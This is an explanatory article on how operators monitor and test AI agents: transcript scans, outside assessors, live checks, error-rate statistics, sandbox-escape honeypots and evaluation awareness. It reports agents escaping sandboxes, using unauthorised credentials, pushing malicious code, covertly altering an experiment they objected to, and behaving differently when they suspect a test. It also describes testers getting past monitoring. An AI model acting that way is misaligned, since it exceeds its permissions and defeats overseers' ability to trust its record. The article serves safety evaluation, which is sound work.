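Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic had already found all four in much smaller sets, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the larger scan as necessary to find them.

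The negative result is only partly reassuring. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but a screen that catches only about half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. The four were also similar, since they all came from cybersecurity tests built by one partner. Reading a random sample of transcripts could not rule out missed incidents either. If people read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded and found nothing, the rest could still include as many as 140,000 bad ones. The scan was also limited to serious incidents involving internet access. Anthropic found the false police tip later in September, when it was already 72 days old.

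The January transcript existed, unchanged, for about seven months before it became a finding. In July, Anthropic asked the right question but left the transcript out of the set it searched, and it learned of the omission only because an outsider needed the files. As a simple precaution, an operator could list every place where its agents run before searching any of them, then compare the number of transcripts from each with the number of runs it paid for.

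The Next Web points out that legal duties to report serious incidents begin once a company knows of them, so a company that never searches its records may have nothing to report. METR (2026) has begun searching its own records, and said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Assessment by outsiders

A company that reviews its own agents chooses which questions to ask and which records to use. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI. An outside assessment has to survey the recorded misbehaviour and test whether the record makes the risk look smaller than it is.

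For the survey, assessors need transcripts from outside the period of a known incident, as the missing batch showed. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the four incidents provides for this and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. In July, Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the models involved, so that investigators could test an explanation by restarting a transcript partway through. In an earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

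Testing the record itself requires someone to try to get past the monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had tested part of Anthropic's monitoring the same way in March and also found new vulnerabilities. If a tester can misbehave without being flagged, a month without flags is weaker evidence that the agents behaved. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools that record agents as security-critical infrastructure.

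Evaluators' access has varied widely between assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

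When outside reviewers get deeper access, the public may be able to check less of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of research, not agents' conduct, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. That seems better than letting the company veto publication, because under a veto readers cannot tell whether a harsher review went unpublished.

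OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, one of them will work on site for six weeks to examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

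### Reviewing later or checking live

A later review can cover the whole run, take longer and apply new questions to old records. Wrongly flagging a run wastes a reader's time but doesn't hold up a customer. The weakness of a later review is delay. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was public for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it in that time, so even a review that same evening would have come too late for them.

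A live check can stop an action before it happens, but it has less information to work with, and its false alarms interrupt good work. Anthropic tested the filters that normally block cyberattacks by its released models. The filters would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth, mostly because they react to any description of a hacking exercise. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of the instructions, before the agent had done anything. With these filters on, the company could not have run the exercises.

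A more selective live check, which judges each proposed action in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The live check would have repeatedly blocked Mythos 5, which the offline monitor missed, but would probably have failed to stop the research model, whose incident the offline monitor caught. Anthropic has since built live monitors specifically for escapes from test environments and reports that they catch such behaviour reliably, though it built them with these incidents in mind.

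Timing also matters within a run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

The choice between a live check and a later review depends largely on how much of the damage someone can undo. Roughly, a live check is worth adding when

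t × p × (L − r) > c + (1 − p) × f × d

where p is the share of actions that are wrong, t the share of those that the check catches, L the loss from a wrong action and r the part of that loss that a later review would recover. On the other side, c is the cost of running the check once, f its false-alarm rate and d the cost of holding up a good action.

Suppose one refund in 1,000 is a duplicate of 180 dollars, and the shop can usually get 100 dollars back if it notices later. A live check that catches 95% of duplicates saves about 7.6 cents per refund. If the check costs a tenth of a cent to run and wrongly holds up 1% of good refunds, at 2 dollars each in staff time, its total cost is about 2.1 cents per refund, so the shop should use it. The shop can still refund missing delivery charges months later, so for those errors r is almost as large as L, and a monthly review of the records would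 do nearly as well as a live check.

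## Testing an agent repeatedly while it is in use

Transcript reviews and live checks cover only the situations that come up in ordinary work. If the payment service loses one reply in 2,000, the shop may wait weeks to see how its agent reacts, and a customer's money will be involved when it happens. In a test, the shop can cause a lost reply as often as it likes.

Many developers test their agents before release. Passing is evidence about the agent they tested, but the agent in use a month later may behave differently.

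### What changes after release

The refund agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and on the complaints it receives. Any of these can change while the agent's code stays the same. In a July 2026 guide to behavioural testing, the software company Red Hat describes an updated agent that passes every conventional test, then runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello". The tests miss the fault because they replace the model with canned replies, so they check the program around the model but not the model's decisions.

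For the shop, at least these events should trigger a new test:

| Event | How the refund agent could go wrong |
|---|---|
| New model or version | It treats a missing reply as a failed payment, where the old version asked a person |
| Edited instructions | A new line about fast service leads it to pay before the warehouse confirms a return |
| Changed tool | The payment service now answers "accepted" instead of "paid", and the agent keeps trying |
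| Wider permissions | The limit rises to 500 dollars, and the agent handles cases it used to pass on |
| Growing memory | It stores a note that one courier always breaks lamps, and stops checking those claims |
| New kinds of complaint | The shop starts selling in a country with different refund law |
| Incident or near miss | The repair fails, or causes a new error |

Some changes, like the silent model update described earlier, happen without notice, so the shop also needs scheduled tests. Red Hat recommends running them nightly against the live agent. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how often to monitor, and the answer probably depends on how much damage the agent could do between tests.

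### Replays, copies and planted cases

The cheapest method is to replay recorded tasks. The shop gives the new version an old complaint, answers its tool calls with the stored replies, and compares what it does with what it should do. This fails once the new version makes a call the old one never made, because the recording has no reply to it. Replay therefore suits single decisions best. The shop can restore the lamp run to the point where the reply went missing, let the agent choose its next call, and repeat this a hundred times without paying anyone.

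To test whole runs, the shop needs a copy of its systems with simulated effects, including a payment service that keeps a ledger but moves no money. The copy can answer any call the agent makes, and the ledger will show whether one complaint led to two refunds. Someone has to confirm that the copy is sealed off, because the test environments in the four Anthropic incidents described earlier were not.

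A third option is to mix known test cases into ordinary work. For example, a shop employee orders a lamp, complains that it arrived broken and waits for the refund, which goes to an account the shop owns. The agent should process this order correctly, unlike a decoy, which it should leave alone. Because the agent handles the order with its current model, memory and permissions, the test covers changes that a test copy of the agent might lack. The shop has to keep the list of test orders where the agent cannot read it. It can run only a few, because the payments are real and somebody has to remove them from the shop's books.

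### Rerunning rules when the model changes

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (September 2025) proposes testing an agent with assertions about the order of its actions, instead of comparing the wording of its outputs. Developers write the assertions in a small language derived from temporal logic while building the agent, and run them again whenever they change its model or logic.

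The experiment used a demonstration program from Google in which a weather agent passes greetings to a second agent and farewells to a third. One assertion reads:

xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather

If control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be to say hello, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. Each run used the same two messages, one asking for a greeting and the weather, and the other asking for the weather in New York.

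When all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all ten runs satisfied every assertion. Three of ten runs violated an assertion after Llama 3.2, a model small enough to run on a laptop, replaced Claude in the greeting and farewell agents. In the failed run that the paper prints, the greeting agent said hello, passed control to itself and told the user it had no live weather data. The user asked again and got the weather, so checking only the last answer would have missed the failure.

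With so few runs, all three failures would fall in the second group of ten about one time in ten even if both versions failed equally often. The printed transcript makes the small model a very plausible cause, but replacing a strong model with a much weaker one is an easier test than most upgrades would be. The paper acknowledges that the assertions cannot judge the meaning of text, and that developers have to write them and connect them to the agent's events by hand.

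An assertion about the agent's next call can also fail when a change to the agent is good. If the assertion requires the next call to say hello, a new version that looks up the user's name first would violate it. Someone then has to decide whether to correct the agent or the assertion.

### Red Hat's behavioural tests

Red Hat's guide tests agents with "golden queries", which are stored questions paired with the tools the agent should call and the words its answer should contain. For "Hello", the list of expected tools is empty. Because an agent can choose different tools on different runs, the test sends each query eight times and passes the agent if its success rate reaches a threshold, such as 85%, which requires at least seven correct runs.

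This catches large changes, such as the needless web searches, but not rare errors. An agent that picks the right tool only 80% of the time would still pass about half of these tests. If an agent pays twice in 1 run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing a duplicate payment in eight runs is less than 1%, and one duplicate wouldn't make the agent fail the test anyway. For payments, the shop should count any duplicate as a failure, whatever the average.

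Red Hat advises reviewing the queries after every change of tools, prompts or models. It also advises waiting to write them if the agent gets new tools every week, since they would go out of date before they became useful.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the job it advertises. Agents that delegate work to one another often choose which agent to use by reading its "agent card", where it lists its own skills. AgentTrust reads the card and writes three kinds of test request. For the refund agent, these might be a complaint about a broken lamp (in scope), a request to book a restaurant (out of scope) and a request to change a delivery address (a near miss, which sounds like the agent's job but isn't).

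If only the agent's answers are visible, a language model scores each one from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the operator can also see the agent's tool calls, AgentTrust adjusts the score:

- An answer gets zero if the agent used a tool that matches none of its declared skills. One such call also reduces the agent's overall trust score to zero.
- An answer gets zero if the agent used no tool where it normally would, for example by giving the weather in Tokyo from memory.
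- The score falls by half if the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused.

An agent's tool calls matter most when they contradict its written response. An agent can use an undeclared tool and then politely refuse the request, and a judge that reads only the refusal will score the agent highly.

Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses, which is plausible, but it gives no counts, detection rate or false-alarm rate. It also lists several weaknesses: AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, its judge may share the agent's blind spots, and the test requests may never cause a complex agent to use its rarer tools.

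AgentTrust would probably miss the double refund, because the request is in scope and the tool is declared. It also leaves failed tool calls out of the scoring, on the grounds that they reflect the service's reliability and not the agent's behaviour. A lost reply could count as such a failure, but the shop needs to test how the agent reacts to one.

### What clean runs prove

Suppose the shop gives its agent 300 test complaints and finds no error. If the agent's true error rate is p, the probability of this result is

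(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p is 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 4.9%. An agent that errs in 1% of runs or more would therefore pass all 300 less than one time in twenty, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The same reasoning gives the 3/n rule used earlier for transcripts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed if all are clean | Runs needed if one fails |
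|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

At an error rate of 1%, a shop that pays 1,000 refunds a day would get ten wrong daily, so 300 clean runs, which only rule out rates above about 1%, are not very reassuring. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. At a hypothetical 5 cents a run, that costs $1,500, which the shop might accept once. But an update to the agent restarts the count. If the model changes every week, the shop would need almost 4,300 runs a day to finish before the next version arrives.

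No formula determines how much of the old evidence still applies after a change. Restarting the count from zero may be stricter than necessary, since a new wording for apologies is unlikely to affect payments, but the needless web searches show that an update can have unexpected effects. A reasonable compromise is to restart the count for the most serious errors and run a short comparison for the rest.

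The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the shop writes 30 complaints and runs each ten times, the 300 runs may provide only 30 separate pieces of evidence. In the worst case, where the complaint alone determines whether the agent errs, the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), shows how easy it is to read too much into a total. The researchers put twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory, each as a research agent that had objected to an experiment, and ran the scenario 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 runs, and Kimi K2.6 took one covert step. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs. Pooled, those runs put the ten models' average rate of covert action below about 1.5%, but any single model's 20 runs are consistent with a rate of up to 14%.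 All 200 runs also used the same scenario, which the researchers had developed mainly against two of the models. They therefore warn that a low rate may only mean that they did not find the version that would lead a given model to act covertly.

Test cases also have to resemble the agent's real work. If one payment in 2,000 has a lost reply, there is an 86% chance that 300 ordinary test complaints will include no lost replies. The shop can do better by causing a lost reply in all 300. If the agent never pays twice in these tests, its duplicate rate after a lost reply is below about 1%, which limits duplicates from this cause to roughly 1 in 200,000 payments. The shop needs a good estimate of how often replies get lost to calculate this limit, and it learns nothing about duplicates with other causes.

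A checker that misses errors weakens the result too. If it catches 80% of them, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate, rather than 1%. Repeating a failed test until it passes weakens the result more. If an agent with a 1% error rate attempts a 300-run test 14 times, it has about an even chance of completing at least one without errors, even if nobody has fixed anything.

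### Tests that leave the wrong access open

In a secure sandbox, an agent that would misuse a stray password can produce the same records as one that would leave it alone, because neither ever finds a password. A clean result then reflects the sandbox's restrictions rather than the agent's behaviour. To measure the agent's behaviour, testers have to deliberately leave available some access that it should not use.

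O'Rahilly and Kaviani's *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately flawed sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment. 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox that protects real systems. The task instructions may mention urgency or include a request to search for something, but they never include an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use what lies outside.

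Siren separately measures whether an agent reaches outside its sandbox, whether it uses what is there, and whether it does so without reasonable authorisation. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Looking around a sandbox can be an ordinary part of fixing a fault, so the first measure alone would make the newer models seem far worse than the third does.

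Anthropic released another set of figures with Mythos 5.2, which should not be mixed with these. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39% is large. These rates don't predict how often a model would do this at work, where most sandboxes have no such opening and most tasks give the model no reason to look for one.

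The test can also be used to compare remedies. According to 杨, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws and "auto mode", which checks each action before it runs. Together these reduced unauthorised use to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The zeros probably overstate somewhat how well the remedies work, because Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode. The scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, so 1,700 clean results would be weaker evidence than 1,700 independent ones.

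The shop could build a small version by sending its agent a valid claim for 250 dollars, which is above the agent's limit, and leaving a staff member's payment token in a shared folder of the simulated system. The agent should pass the case to a person. If it pays with the token instead, the customer receives the right amount and an outcome check passes, but the shop learns that its agent had stayed within the limit only because no such token was available.

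### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

If the same share applied to the shop's 300 clean runs, only 12 would come from an agent that had not considered that it might be being tested, and 12 clean runs are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. This is a worst case because it counts the other 288 runs as no evidence. An agent can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as usual. A complaint about a lamp also looks less like an alignment evaluation than an invitation to sabotage does.

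It therefore matters more whether suspicion of a test changes what a model does than how often the model is suspicious. For its system card on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in audit transcripts and a judge score the findings. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a model could score 43% whether awareness made it more careful or more reckless.

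A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks an examiner is watching, in which case the test understates the risk, or it may behave badly because it thinks nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK institute's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That advice is hard to dispute after the July incident, because the model was wrong about who was real.

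Good behaviour is harder to interpret because a model may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this setting, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether improved training or recognition of the test explains this. In separate tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised an evaluation.

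A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding every run in which it mentions one does not solve the problem. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that simple classifiers could detect this recognition in a model's internal activations. That helps developers, but an operator who rents a closed model cannot see its activations. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects models to get better at concealing their awareness as they become more capable.

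### Realistic tests and evidence from use

One response is to make the tests harder to recognise. Evaluators have built simulated coding sessions that several models from 2025 could tell from real ones only slightly better than chance. But hiding the signs of a test takes care. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

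The agent could recognize the shop's copy by customers with no history, orders all dated the same morning or a payment service that answers instantly. Building test cases from old complaints, with names and addresses replaced, would remove some of these signs, and planting test orders in the live queue would remove more.

The shop can also measure the effect directly by running the same complaints with and without obvious signs of a test. If the agent makes duplicate payments equally often in both sets, recognizing a test probably has little influence on that error. However, an agent that recognizes both sets as tests will behave the same way in both, so the comparison depends on how realistic the second set is.

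The other reply is to monitor the agent in ordinary use, which requires no convincing simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored contained certain unwanted actions, all of them aimed at finishing the user's task. An agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one task, so the share of affected tasks could be much higher. The figure also excludes any unwanted actions the monitor missed.

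For duplicate refunds, the shop has better evidence, because every payment appears in the payment service's ledger. If the agent stayed the same all month, 30,000 refunds with no duplicates support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of duplicates, without any tests. But real customers carried the risk while the shop collected that evidence, and if no replies were lost that month, the shop still doesn't know what its agent does when a reply is lost.
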